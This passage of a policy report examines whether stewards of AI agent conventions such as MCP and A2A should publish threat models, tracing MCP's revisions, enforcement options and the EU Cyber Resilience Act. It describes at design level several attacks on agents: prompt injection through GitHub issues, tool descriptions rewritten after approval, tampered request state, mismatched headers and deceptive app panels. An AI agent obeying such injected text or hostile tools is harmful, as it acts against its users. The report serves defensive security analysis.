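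The same applies to the twelve threat categories in the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026). They include faulty trust boundaries, missing integrity checks and supply-chain failures, which together cover much of what went wrong in the MCP cases. But the list appeared in March 2026, when the WhatsApp, GitHub and Inspector cases were already public.

A fairer test would count only the flaws that authors could have known about before release. Three of A2A's 11 flaws involve denial of service, which has been on RFC 3552's list since 2003. Researchers were writing about prompt injection in 2022, two years before MCP appeared. The standard lists help less with a server that changes its tool's description after approval, because none of RFC 3552's seven attacks covers this.

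Designers may also answer a good question poorly. The specialists who wrote OAuth's threat model missed serious attacks, and a designer who has overlooked a danger once may overlook it again when writing the document. The known faults are also a biased sample, because they leave out flaws that nobody has found and threats that authors would have spent time analysing without benefit.

A2ABreak partly avoids the hindsight problem, because its researchers started from the specification and looked for flaws they didn't yet know about. Their results show that the text contained enough information to find 11 problems. But they had a purpose-built tool, and a specification author filling in a template might have found only a few.

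MCP may soon provide better evidence, because its proposals include dated security sections. Researchers could count how many of the faults found later were already described in those sections.

### Ratings that came before the attacks

Anbiaee and colleagues relied less on known incidents. They rated twelve risks in each of four protocols: MCP, A2A, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol. Agora lets agents negotiate how they will communicate, and the Agent Network Protocol helps agents find and identify one another.

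The researchers scored each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two scores, counting a result of 6 or 9 as high risk. They based the scores on the protocols' designs and expert judgement because there were too few incidents to measure how often attacks happened. They rated MCP's overall risk as high in operation and during updates, and A2A's as moderate in operation.

The ratings can help a company decide where to look first, but they are too general to show whether an author would have found a particular flaw. One of the twelve risks, "insufficient control over data exchange", could describe dozens of different attacks, so a high rating for it doesn't identify the missing rule.

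The A2A ratings also show that a general assessment can miss a specific danger. Anbiaee and colleagues expected data leaks in A2A to be limited, partly because the protocol "does not automatically carry along context". But Lotfi and colleagues found that a client could enter another client's context and get answers based on its history. The two teams may have studied different versions of A2A, but only Lotfi and colleagues described the attack in enough detail for the maintainers to fix it.

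The payment experiment by Anbiaee and colleagues is more useful to a designer than their ratings. They state a precise rule, that a request meant for one provider's tool must never run on an attacker's, and then try to break it. A threat model with rules like that would give reviewers claims they could disprove.

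## Can threat models keep up with conventions that change every few months?

A threat model can keep up with a fast-changing convention if its maintainers can update it separately from the specification. But the people best able to update it are usually busy with the next version of the convention.

One argument against a requirement is that releases would have to wait for the few engineers who understand both a new protocol's design and how somebody might attack it to write the threat model. A few months later the design changes, and a developer who trusts the old document may rely on a defence that no longer exists. Authors who expect their document to go out of date will write boilerplate. Meanwhile, a rival convention without the rule ships first and developers build on that instead, so they don't benefit from the threat model.

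MCP's history gives that last point some support. As Dhamsania (2026) points out in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, MCP launched with no authorization framework. Its main official libraries now get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the release announcement from the Model Context Protocol (2026). AGENTS.md also spread without any committee's approval. But a page describing the likely attackers could have been written in a few days, and it is very unlikely that either convention would have lost its lead over so short a delay.

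### Five revisions in 21 months

MCP has published a new revision about every five months on average, and each one since the first has changed how clients get access to servers:

| Revision | Days since the previous one | Main changes in authorization |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | – | No framework. Developers chose their own methods. |
| 26 March 2025 | 141 | A first framework, based on OAuth 2.1. |
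| 18 June 2025 | 84 | Separate authorization servers issue the access tokens. Clients must state which server a token is for. |
| 25 November 2025 | 160 | Clients can ask for more access in steps. They can identify themselves with a document published at a web address. |
| 28 July 2026 | 245 | Clients must check which authorization server replied, if the reply identifies it. Credentials belong to the server that issued them. The older way of registering clients is deprecated. |

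The gaps between versions have grown since the middle of 2025. The shortest was 84 days, when maintainers were still reversing recent decisions. In March 2025 they added a way to send several requests in one batch, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists the removal of that feature in June.

Some of the authorization changes addressed dangers known before MCP existed. The check on replies added in July 2026 defends against OAuth's mix-up attack, which has been known since 2016 and was covered by IETF guidance in January 2025. MCP adopted OAuth in March 2025 but did not add the check until 16 months later. In May 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the release candidate described this kind of attack as "more prevalent" where one client deals with many servers.

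An author who had reviewed OAuth's published threats in March 2025 would have had a good chance of finding that gap. So MCP may have changed quickly partly because this analysis was skipped at the start, and a threat model might have made a later change unnecessary. Other changes had different motives. Parecki (2025) wrote that the June 2025 update was meant to make MCP more compatible with existing OAuth systems.

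Frequent revisions also leave old servers out of date. Dhamsania warns that a server built in MCP's first year probably relies on assumptions that the specification has since dropped. Because several revisions are in use at once, a threat model for MCP has to list the revisions each threat applies to.

### What moved in July 2026

The July revision is the hardest test of whether a threat model could keep up, because it was the largest since launch. It removed some dangers and moved others elsewhere.

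The first group of dangers comes from state that clients now hold. Earlier versions let a server keep a connection open while it waited for a user's answer. Under the new rules the server hands its notes to the client and forgets the request:

1. An agent asks a server to delete some files.
2. The server wants confirmation. It returns the question "Delete 3 files?" with a block of data, called the request state, that records how far it had got.
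3. The client puts the question to the user. It then sends the original request again with the answer and the request state.
4. Any copy of the server can read the request state and finish the job.

A malicious client could alter the request state between steps 2 and 4. In the example the maintainers published with the release candidate, the state is encoded text that anyone can decode, containing a step number and the names of three files. The example was only an illustration, but a server built that way might check permissions in step 2 and then, in step 4, delete any files whose names the client had added.

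The final specification deals with this well. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), servers MUST treat the request state as attacker-controlled. If the state affects access or what the server does, they MUST protect it against tampering, for example with a cryptographic code that only the server can compute. They SHOULD also tie it to one user and one request and make it expire soon. The page also documents the remaining risk that a client could use the state more than once, since these measures don't guarantee single use. A server that redeems vouchers, for example, has to enforce that itself.

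The software library determines how much of this protection a developer gets automatically. According to Model Context Protocol's beta documentation for TypeScript, the library applies no protection of its own but offers a helper that developers can switch on. For Python, Model Context Protocol's *request_state* describes a component that seals every outgoing value and checks every value that returns.

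Handles, the identifiers that replaced sessions, are the other kind of state that clients hold. Pik (2026), in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, argues that handles are easier to steal than session identifiers, because anything in a conversation can end up in a bug report or a shared transcript. Alexander, who proposed the change, had already noted the same risk from chat logs and copied text, but called it a change in exposure, not a new class of vulnerability. Sessions had also been vulnerable in the official Python library, whose session manager accepted a session identifier without checking that it belonged to the person using it, so any other logged-in user who obtained one could take over the session.

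That weakens the argument in Kale (2026), *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, that the revision shifted enforcement from the protocol to developers. At least some of the enforcement for sessions was never in the protocol. But Kale is right that each server's developer now has to check who is presenting a handle.

The second change concerns message headers. A web request to an MCP server has a body, which contains the instruction, and headers, which describe the request. Since July, the headers must also name the method and the tool, so that a company's gateway can direct traffic without reading the body. An attacker could name a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the body. The gateway would let the request through, and the server would run the dangerous tool.

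The Model Context Protocol's proposal for these headers describes this attack and several variants, such as posing as another customer to escape a request limit. Servers that read the body MUST reject any request whose headers and body disagree. The proposal also covers a danger created by the pace of change. Servers on older revisions don't have to compare the two, so a gateway that relies on the headers to enforce a policy SHOULD reject requests from those revisions.

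The third change is MCP Apps, now an official extension, which lets a server display a small web page, such as a form or dashboard, inside the AI application. *The New MCP Specification*, an analysis by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri for the security company Akamai, describes how an attacker could store a hostile script through a tool and have it run when someone else opens the page. The extension confines each page to a sandbox, so the script shouldn't be able to take over the application, but it can still show a convincing fake prompt and send off whatever the user types. Pik gives the example of a page that copies a code editor's login window.

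According to the Model Context Protocol proposal for MCP Apps, its protections follow from a threat model. Besides the sandbox, they include application review of a page before it is displayed, a record of messages between the panel and the application, and user consent. None of these reliably stops a person from believing a well-made fake, so that risk would fit well in the threat model's section on residual risks.

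A threat model written for the November 2025 revision would have needed roughly these changes in July:

| Threat in the model | After the July revision |
|---|---|
| An attacker steals a session identifier | Rewrite for stolen handles |
| A server prompts the user out of nowhere | Shorten, since servers can now ask only while handling a request |
| A client confuses two authorization servers | Update the defence |
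| A client tampers with a paused request | New |
| Header and body disagree | New |
| A server draws a deceptive panel | New, for applications that support MCP Apps |
| A stranger's GitHub issue steers the agent | No change |
| A server rewrites a tool after approval | No change to the threat, but easier to detect |
| An attacker chooses the command that starts a local server | No change |

Another analyst would choose different entries and get a different count. On this list, two thirds of the document would have been wrong or incomplete, so the objection that threat models for MCP go out of date is correct, though some parts last longer than others. The three unchanged threats caused much of the trouble in the known MCP cases. They come from models reading text and from software starting other software, and redesigning the connection between client and server did little to address either.

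Outsiders who tried to track the revision made mistakes that a maintained document could have prevented. Zavodchik and colleagues credited the revision with the move to OAuth 2.1, but MCP had made that move in March 2025. Pik wrote that Roots, a feature that tells servers which folders to work in, "no longer exists". Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists it as deprecated, and it still works. Pik also treated Roots as a barrier that kept agents away from other files. But a server learned which folders were permitted by requesting the list from the client, and a hostile server could presumably skip that request.

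### A year's notice

The July revision came with a policy that should make future removals slower. *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) gives every feature one of three states: active, deprecated or removed. A feature must stay deprecated for at least twelve months after the release of the revision that first marks it as deprecated. Roots, for example, can't be removed before 28 July 2027. The maintainers can shorten the period to as little as ninety days if only removal would help and either attackers are exploiting the feature or somebody has published a security advisory about it.

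This partly weakens the objection. A threat model entry about a feature in the specification will now stay relevant for at least a year after the maintainers decide to drop that feature. The change that moved the most risk in July was Alexander's proposal, which removed sessions in a "clean break" with no deprecation period. A similar removal would now need a year's notice.

The policy does not limit additions, however. The maintainers expect many new capabilities to arrive first as optional extensions, which have their own maintainers and version numbers. That should keep the core specification and its threat model steadier, but somebody will have to analyse each extension and how it interacts with the rest. Deprecation also makes the threat model longer for a while, because it has to cover both the old feature and its replacement. MCP now has two ways for a client to register with an authorization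 server, and attackers can choose whichever is weaker.

Removing a feature can create risk too. When the maintainers removed sessions, they also had to drop a command that listed running tasks, because without sessions a server couldn't safely tell whose tasks to show. Under Delimarsky's policy, a proposal to deprecate a feature needs the usual section on security, but the later removal doesn't need another proposal. That security analysis will therefore be at least a year old when the feature is removed, and other parts of the protocol may have changed by then.

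Delimarsky's own three-sentence security section shows that a quick analysis takes little effort but can miss risks. In it, Delimarsky states that none of the policy's effects raise security concerns, gives a reason, and adds that a predictable way to retire unsafe features is a benefit. The section doesn't mention that the policy keeps a feature in the specification for at least ninety days after the maintainers deprecate it, even if attackers are using it. The delay may be justified because developers need time to switch, but it is a residual risk.

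### An argument on W3C's mailing list

In March 2026, people who write and review web standards argued about the same problem in a message thread. A message by Onofri (2026), who works on security at W3C, includes most of the thread.

Manu Sporny, who runs a company that works on digital credentials, began the discussion. His group was about to move several specifications into a W3C working group and needed separate sections on security and privacy, while W3C was also encouraging threat models. The worst outcome, he wrote, would be having to write all three, since they would repeat one another. He later proposed keeping the security and privacy sections but having each point to a single threat model, and asked whether reviewers would accept that (Sporny, 2026).

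Tom Jones, another participant, objected to settling the threat analysis when a specification is finished. Doing so seemed to assume that authors could have the final word on threats at that point, an assumption he called "demonstrably false". He wanted a separate analysis that people could update, preferably every year, without reopening the standard.

Joe Andrieu replied that nobody was asking for a final threat model. He described a threat model as a record of the specification writers' best thinking at the time, closer to "self-disclosure" than to a list of everything that could go wrong. He thought a complete one would be impossible, because somebody writing about CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, can't also cover counterfeit chips in the reader's phone. His solution is to include a diagram of the system, so readers can see that anything not in it is out of scope.

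A dated statement of the threats considered is a good answer to the claim that threats are unknowable in advance. A newly discovered attack makes the statement incomplete but not false, and the date warns readers of that. Andrieu liked Jones's idea of separate updates and suggested a registry where people could add threats and responses after the working group had finished.

Sporny disagreed with Jones about separate documents. He wrote that most working groups already have a process for updating their specifications, and that an extra document brings extra procedure, so people stop updating it. Onofri's view was closer to Jones's. He prefers to keep the threat model as a note, which a group can revise more easily than a finished standard, and to use the specification's security section to tell readers what the group did about each threat. He mentioned the Vibration API, which lets web pages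 make a phone vibrate. Websites abused it after browsers had adopted it, and the group had to return to the specification. But Onofri conceded that nobody had yet found a good way to keep the two documents consistent.

Sporny's warning is worth taking seriously, because revising the IETF's security guidelines was also nobody's job, and two attempts failed. W3C standards also change much more slowly than MCP. The yearly review Jones wants would have missed MCP's batching feature, which was removed 84 days after it was added.

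### Two documents with separate versions

The thread points to a design that would suit agent conventions, in which the specification changes only when the maintainers publish a revision and is linked to a threat model with its own version number.

The rules stay in the specification. A developer who builds a product for the July 2026 revision needs to know that its MUSTs won't suddenly change. The threat model gives the reasons for those rules and lists what they don't cover. Each entry has a date, the revisions it applies to, a link to the rule that addresses it, and the residual risk. Old versions stay available so anyone can see what the authors knew at the time.

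Suppose a researcher discovers in October that certain prompts can make a model reveal handles. The maintainers could add an entry the same week, mark it as affecting the July revision, and tell developers what to do until the next revision. Any new rule would wait for that revision. Under a single-document design, the maintainers would have to either reopen the specification or leave developers uninformed for months.

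MCP already has most of the material for a threat model, but it is in the wrong places. Alexander's discussion of where handles may leak is in a proposal, as is the analysis of mismatched headers. The maintainers keep accepted proposals as historical records and send readers to the current specification for up-to-date requirements. Developers who follow this guidance will find the rules but miss some of the reasoning behind them. Moving those passages into a shared threat model would mostly involve copying and editing.

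To keep the two documents consistent, each proposal could list the entries it adds, changes or makes obsolete. Alexander's proposal would have replaced the entry on stolen sessions. Someone proposing a small change could write that it affects no entry and give a reason, which is about as much work as the present rule requires. This would address Sporny's complaint about duplication, since authors would edit one shared account instead of describing the protocol again each time.

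Threat models for file formats would need less revision. AGENTS.md has hardly any rules that could change, but agents do change how they treat the file. The steward might need to revise a one-page threat model only when a major agent started giving such files more authority.

### What it costs

Onofri writes that finding out how the system works takes him the most time in a security review, especially when a specification is long and has no diagram, because he has to reverse-engineer what its authors had in mind. Requiring authors to describe the system would move this work from scarce reviewers to people who already know how it works and can describe it faster. A privacy reviewer could use the same description. Onofri doesn't say how many hours this step takes, and authors with no security background would still need help with the next step, finding the threats.

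There is less evidence on delay. The late security review of the IETF's draft on network operations did little harm, but we can't tell from one case how much time such reviews normally add. The IETF publishes the dates of review requests and reviews, so a researcher could measure how long drafts wait for a security reviewer after all other work is finished. Earlier waiting doesn't delay a draft, because other work on it is still under way.

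MCP's schedule for its July release had room for a review. Alexander submitted the proposal to remove sessions on 11 March, and the maintainers locked the release candidate on 21 May, leaving developers ten weeks to test it. Pik published an analysis one week into that period. Akamai published its own on 25 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *New MCP specification kills old risks but opens fresh attack surfaces* (2026). Both companies sell security products and had reason to emphasise the dangers, and both made errors. But their analyses show that outsiders could produce a usable list of threats within five weeks, without delaying the release.

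However, the design is already locked when the ten weeks of testing begin, so that is a poor time to discover a design fault. A first version of the threat model would have to exist before the lock, leaving the testing period for corrections. The maintainers have already accepted a comparable burden for compatibility, since a proposal that changes the protocol can no longer become final until someone has added a matching test to the official suite.

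AI could reduce the cost of searching for threats. A2ABreak, the tool that searched A2A's specification for flaws, is cheap enough to run that a steward could repeat the search on every revision. Attackers can afford it too, which makes it riskier to publish a specification that nobody has searched for flaws.

Its costs come from a single specification, though, and don't show how long specialists would have needed without the tool. When the researchers gave the language model the specification directly, without the tool, it found no valid attacks. If a maintainer pasted a specification into a chatbot and published the answer, most of the listed threats would probably sound plausible but be wrong.

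People would still have to check whether the analysis describes the system developers actually run, and whether a rule elsewhere already stops an attack. They would also have to decide for themselves which risks to accept, because that depends on who would be harmed and what the steward is prepared to defend in public. AI also makes boilerplate easier to produce. A reviewer can often spot a lazy paragraph written by a person, but generated boilerplate may run to several pages and list all the right attacks. The quickest test is to pick one entry, follow its link to the rule in the specification, and see whether the rule would stop the attack.

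## What exactly could be required, and who could enforce it?

A steward could require anything from a heading to a working test. To compare the options, take the MCP tool that changes after a user has approved it. Suppose somebody were proposing MCP's tool lists for the first time:

| If the steward required | The author would have to produce |
|---|---|
| A security section | Some text, possibly "none" |
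| Answers to set questions | An account of who can change a tool, and whether MCP protects the user from that |
| A table of threats | A row for the changed tool, with a link to a rule or an admission that the risk remains |
| Outside review | Replies to specialists who don't share the author's assumptions |
| A protection | The fingerprint check, with or without an explanation |
| Tests | A check for every rule in the proposal, and nothing for a rule that isn't there |

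### Headings, questions and tables

A rule could require only that a convention include a security section. This would take almost no effort to meet, and an editor with no security training could enforce it, but a section that says there are no security concerns would satisfy it. MCP's proposals already have to state their security implications, so the rule would change nothing for them, but it would be new for a format like AGENTS.md.

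Authors disclose more when they answer set questions. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts cloud software such as Kubernetes and is also part of the Linux Foundation, has a template called *Self-assessment*. In it, maintainers describe which parts of their system are isolated from one another, what isolates them, and which security checks happen as they interact. They then list goals, meaning the guarantees the project intends to provide, and non-goals, meaning protections that a reasonable reader might wrongly expect. In the template's example, an invented program called Flibble has the goal of letting only people with a key change its data. Stopping a key holder from overloading the servers with data is a non-goal.

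Non-goals would suit agent conventions well. For example, MCP's maintainers could write that the protocol doesn't prevent a model from following instructions in a tool's result. A developer who read that would know to add a defence.

The weakness of set questions is that authors answer only those. CNCF's template has no heading for attackers, so maintainers could complete it without considering a hostile server developer. It also has questions about programming languages and build pipelines, which the steward of a text format would have to leave blank. Somebody would need to write a separate set of questions for agent conventions.

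A table that links every threat to a requirement or a stated residual risk is easier to check, because a reviewer can go through it row by row and spot any empty cells. Developers can also see, without reading the whole specification, which threats the steward has left to them. But a table with no empty cells can still omit the worst threat, because an author won't add a row for an attack they never thought of. An author could also write "accepted" in every row, though publishing such a table would be embarrassing.

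### Review by outsiders

CNCF has detailed rules for the joint assessments that its more mature projects can go through. A lead reviewer recruits at least two others. All reviewers declare conflicts of interest, which can be "hard", such as being a maintainer or having a large financial interest in the project, or "soft", such as using the project at work. They ask clarifying questions first, so that they can use the three weeks set aside for the assessment to examine security rather than settle definitions. The project has the final say on its self-assessment, but the reviewers have the final say on the joint assessment, so maintainers can't delete a finding they dislike.

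CNCF's *TAG-Security and Compliance Security Assessment (TSSA) Process* describes assessments that aim to find design flaws. Programming errors and badly configured installations are out of scope, and a completed assessment is neither an audit nor an endorsement. Design flaws are also the faults that written threat models seem most likely to catch.

Outside review is the best remedy for an author's blind spots, but qualified reviewers are scarce. The IETF already struggles to get security reviews on time. For agent conventions, CNCF's conflict-of-interest rules would make reviewers even harder to find, since most people who know MCP well enough to review it probably use it at work. A steward could pay reviewers, but they would then have a reason to please whoever might hire them again.

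### Protections instead of documents

Instead of requiring a documented threat model, a steward could require the defences themselves. The IETF has done this for its standards since RFC 3365. Required defences protect users even if nobody reads the specification's reasoning, and OAuth providers implemented compulsory measures more often than optional ones.

But the steward needs the same analysis to know which protection to require, and no protection against hostile text works every time. An early mandate can also make a weak defence permanent. If MCP's libraries had been required to use a command filter like Flowise's, the developers using those libraries would have relied on a defence that OX Security bypassed in one step.

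### SEP-2484 and compulsory tests

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) already require one kind of evidence. SEP-2484, from March 2026, makes a proposal's final status depend on conformance tests. The July revision was the first it applied to, according to Carleton (2026), a core maintainer who works on the tests.

The rule is meant to close the gap between the specification and the software. MCP's specification is in English, and the developers of each software library have to turn it into code. When tests arrived late, or not at all, two libraries that both claimed to comply could turn out to disagree. For a proposal that changes the protocol's visible behaviour, the process now goes like this:

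1. The core maintainers accept the proposal.
2. Somebody, often the author, writes a scenario, which is a program that exercises the new behaviour.
3. A traceability file goes with it. The file has a row for every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal, and each row names a check or gives a reason for not having one.
4. The scenario has to pass when somebody runs it against the proposal's reference implementation.
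5. The proposal's sponsor confirms that every rule has a row, and marks the proposal final.

The test suite's maintainers review the test code, and the sponsor doesn't have to read it. Failing a SHOULD produces only a warning. If a test conflicts with the specification, the test has a bug.

Libraries also face a sanction. The Model Context Protocol project sorts them into tiers, requiring a score of 100% for the first tier and 80% for the second, so a developer choosing between two libraries can see which one follows the specification more closely.

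Tests have an advantage over any document because nobody can pass them with boilerplate. Writing them also exposes vague wording. The traceability file makes omissions visible. SEP-2484 gives the example of a proposal with ten MUSTs and eight exclusions, where the sponsor should ask whether the author stopped early.

The tests cover only what another party to the exchange can detect: messages, side effects of a connection such as status codes and redirects, and a local server's output and exit codes. Delimarsky's rule that an application MUST show the whole command before installing a local server concerns what appears on a screen, so under SEP-2484 it needs a row with an explanation but no test. A proposal made up entirely of such rules needs no scenario, and security recommendations about hardening an implementation are exempt.

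Many of the most important defences for agents are of this kind. Consent dialogs, sandboxes and limits on what the model can read operate inside the host application. The fingerprint rule for changed tools would be only partly testable. A test server could detect whether the host still called a changed tool, but not whether the host had passed the new description to the model. If the host's developer allowed it, testers could check this by replacing the model with a program that records everything it receives.

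Tests also can't reveal a missing rule. A2A's specification didn't define who owned a context, so a product could have passed a test of every rule and still let a stranger read a company's history. SEP-2484 acknowledges part of this limit in its security section, which states that the proposal "does not mandate security-specific coverage" beyond what each proposal's MUSTs already require.

Compulsory tests could discourage firm rules. A rule marked MAY needs no row, and the sponsor decides what counts as a normative requirement, so MCP's sentence on consent, which uses a lower-case "must", could be left out of the file. An author who is short of time therefore has some reason to write the next rule the same way.

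SEP-2484 is still a useful template, because its file links requirements to tests and a threat model links threats to requirements. Together, they would let a reader start from an attack, find the rule that addresses it, and see whether anybody has tested that rule. The maintainers require tests only after acceptance, so that nobody wastes effort testing a proposal that never gets that far. A threat model would have to be ready before the vote, because it is supposed to influence the decision.

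### The case for leaving security to builders

Opponents of any rule make a serious argument that a convention should do one small job and leave protection to products. A steward doesn't know where people will use a convention. The company that deploys an agent knows what data it holds and which staff can approve an action, and it suffers the loss if something goes wrong. It can also act at once, whereas a steward has to wait for the next revision and then for everyone to adopt it. OX Security got roughly this answer from several companies about local servers.

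The argument is stronger for young projects. *Catch Them Early* (Surtani, 2026) describes maintainers whose projects plainly fill a need but couldn't meet the Agentic AI Foundation's old entry conditions. One project had gone viral with a single maintainer. If that person had to complete a 70-page threat model, they would probably produce a bad one or abandon the project.

But Surtani, the foundation's chief technology officer, also argues that governance is "cheap to install and expensive to retrofit" at this stage. He means neutral ownership and decision-making, but the same holds for design. CNCF's *Strengthening Cloud Native Security* says that waiting to address security means "more expensive and painful fixes". It is promoting CNCF's own assessments, so the claim is to be expected, but the slow repair of OAuth supports it.

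The opposing view is strongest against compulsory protections, because a steward that picks them early may pick badly for settings it has never seen, and much weaker against requiring a short document. If security is the builders' job, they need to know which threats the steward has left to them, and only the steward can tell them that with authority. A light rule for early conventions could therefore require just one page listing the threats a convention does not address.

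### What the foundations ask for

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) is an obvious choice to enforce a requirement, since it hosts all four main conventions. It currently asks for little on security. Its advice to applicants says it looks for projects with "clear governance and security practices" but doesn't define them. As of June 2026, AAIF's *Agentic AI Foundation Project Proposals* required a majority of the whole Technical Committee to vote for a project and then the Governing Board to approve it.

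The foundation has since added an entry stage called Sandbox, below the existing Growth and Impact stages. CNCF also has three stages, and attaches specific security conditions to the upper two:

| Stage | AAIF's criteria, as Surtani describes them | CNCF's main security conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox (both) | A working implementation, an active maintainer, and either early outside interest or a credible case for the project | None. Projects join without due diligence. |
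| Growth (AAIF), Incubation (CNCF) | Production use by two unaffiliated organisations, six months of code from at least two organisations, and a growth plan | A self-assessment, a process for reporting flaws, and a basic badge from the Open Source Security Foundation |
| Impact (AAIF), Graduation (CNCF) | Use on a wide scale | All of the above, and a security review by a third party |

The CNCF column draws on CNCF's *Incubation Due Diligence* and *Graduation Due Diligence*, the templates for judging a project's application to move up, and on CNCF's guide for the people who judge those applications. Surtani mentions no security criterion at any AAIF stage. Sandbox projects get a neutral home and standard infrastructure, but no funding, marketing or security scanning.

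AAIF could copy much of this. CNCF has a short route for very new projects, which can document their threat model and security design and get initial feedback without a detailed review. AAIF's security and privacy working group could draft a rule. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) lists it among seven working groups tasked with making proposals to the Governing Board and the Technical Committee. Each of the eight top-tier member companies has a seat on the Technical Committee, and several of them sell agents, so they would be writing conditions for conventions that their own products use.

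AAIF's sanctions work best on projects that need the foundation's support. It can refuse to admit or promote a project, and Sandbox projects have twelve months to apply for Growth before the committee discusses archiving them. These sanctions have little force against MCP, which had millions of users before the foundation existed and, as Surtani notes, "comfortably" met the old entry requirements. AAIF could also withhold benefits such as conference slots and discounted computing, but MCP would easily survive without them, and the foundation has promised its projects control over technical matters.

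The core maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) could act without the foundation. MCP's rules require a Process SEP to change the proposal process, and the maintainers used one to introduce the test requirement. They could use another to bar sponsors from putting a proposal on the agenda until its author lists the threats it adds, changes or removes. Until then, the proposal would stay a draft. This is probably the easiest effective sanction for anyone to impose, and it needs no new institution. However, it depends on a small group of maintainers choosing to take on more work.

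### Agent work at the IETF and W3C

The IETF has the strongest means of enforcement, because a protocol can't become an RFC without a security section. But this rule applies only to work that people bring there, and the IETF's agent work is at an early stage.

In March 2026 the IETF held a session to survey agent projects. According to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*, the organisers also wanted to cover work at W3C, the Linux Foundation and 3GPP, which writes mobile network standards. In *Agent Communication Protocols*, Krishnan (2026) then requested a meeting to discuss forming a working group. The meeting took place in Vienna on 23 July.

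The meeting didn't settle much. Its IETF slides list questions for attendees, including whether the IETF was the right venue and whether the proposed scope was right. Hayes, in *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability*, reports strong support for a group but a count of 38 to 124 against the initial scope. Hayes describes the group as chartered, but the IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) are more cautious, because shows of hands are not binding and the mailing list still had to confirm any consensus.

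A second proposed group, on how agents find one another, had 12 drafts but didn't get a charter at the same week of meetings, Hayes reports in *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support*. The charter text in IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN)* covers how a client learns what type of agent it has found, how to reach it and which protocols it supports. An attacker might falsify any of this information, just as they might falsify the untested skill claims on A2A's agent cards.

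People have also posted individual drafts. Kasselman (2026) describes how to authenticate agents and control their access with existing standards, and looks for gaps in those standards. *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* proposes a group on tracing what agents do for others. The first problem it lists is the difficulty of attributing an action to a particular user, agent or act of delegation. Lotfi and colleagues found the same fault, among others, in A2A.

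Sarker (2026), a draft comparing existing agent protocols, shows why a steward should describe its own system. It describes MCP as working mainly within one organisation's domain, with connections that people set up by hand. But Nalley relays an MCP maintainer's warning that the protocol has to connect clients and servers with no prior relationship. An IETF reviewer who accepted Sarker's description would have little reason to worry about unknown servers when assessing a threat model for MCP.

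If any of this work becomes an RFC, it will have a security section and an expert will review it. The IETF would therefore enforce the requirement well, but its reviewers would start from RFC 3552, whose guidance doesn't fit agents.

W3C also requires review only for specifications on its standards track. WebMCP, a proposal for letting web pages offer tools to an agent in the browser, began in a W3C community group, which can publish reports without the wide review that a standard needs.

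### Registries and large clients

A registry can refuse to list a server or a skill, and a large client can refuse to load one. Either decision takes effect much faster than a new standard. Google's Chrome browser set a precedent in 2018, when it began rejecting new website certificates that don't appear in public logs. The companies that issue certificates had to comply or lose Chrome's users.

The makers of a popular coding agent could also announce that the agent will support a new convention or MCP extension only if its steward has published a threat model. A steward that refused would lose users, which is a stronger sanction than any a foundation has.

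Relying on registries and clients for enforcement has two problems. First, registries have not been strict so far, and most of them accepted OX Security's test server. Second, the largest clients come from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which also created the main conventions. These companies would find it harder to demand documentation from themselves than from a newcomer. A published rule that applied equally to their own formats would help with both problems.

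### NIST and public buyers

In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards and open protocols for agents, along with research on their security and identity. It had already asked the public for information on how to secure agents. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so if it published a threat-model template for agent conventions, nobody would have to use it.

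Government buyers could make the template a condition of purchase. A department could refuse to buy agents that rely on conventions without a threat model, and vendors who wanted the contract would then press the stewards for one. The US has tried something similar. NIST's framework for secure software development recommends threat modelling, and from 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to collect signed statements from suppliers confirming that they followed practices based on the framework. In early 2026 the office withdrew the general requirement as too burdensome and left the choice to each agency. A signed statement is also weaker evidence than a threat model, because the buyer never sees the analysis.

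### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to legally requiring a written threat model. It binds manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which broadly means software and hardware that can connect to a device or network and are supplied commercially in the EU. Importers and distributors have lighter duties.

Manufacturers have to assess the product's cybersecurity risks, document the assessment, and update it while they support the product. The assessment has to consider the product's intended purpose, how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and the environment it will run in. If one of the Act's security requirements doesn't apply, manufacturers have to justify that in writing, much as RFC 3552 requires authors to explain why an attack is out of scope. They can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover,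 whichever is higher, for breaking the main obligations.

A company that sells a coding agent as a desktop program is a manufacturer under the Act. A service that people use only through a website is mostly outside the Act unless it is part of a product, so many remote MCP servers won't be covered. A specification isn't a product, so the Act doesn't require anybody to write a threat model for MCP's specification or the AGENTS.md format. MCP's official libraries are software, though, and may be covered.

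The Act has a separate category, "open-source software stewards", for organisations other than manufacturers that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. This is narrower than "steward" in the sense of anyone who maintains a convention. The Linux Foundation would probably qualify as the steward of MCP's libraries. Stewards in this category must document a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report some vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They don't have to produce the risk assessment required of manufacturers, and the authorities can't fine them. A volunteer who only contributes code has none of these duties.

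Under the Act as adopted, manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and the risk assessment and most other obligations apply from 11 December 2027. A product already on the market by then comes under those later obligations only if its manufacturer substantially modifies it, which will probably happen soon for most agents.

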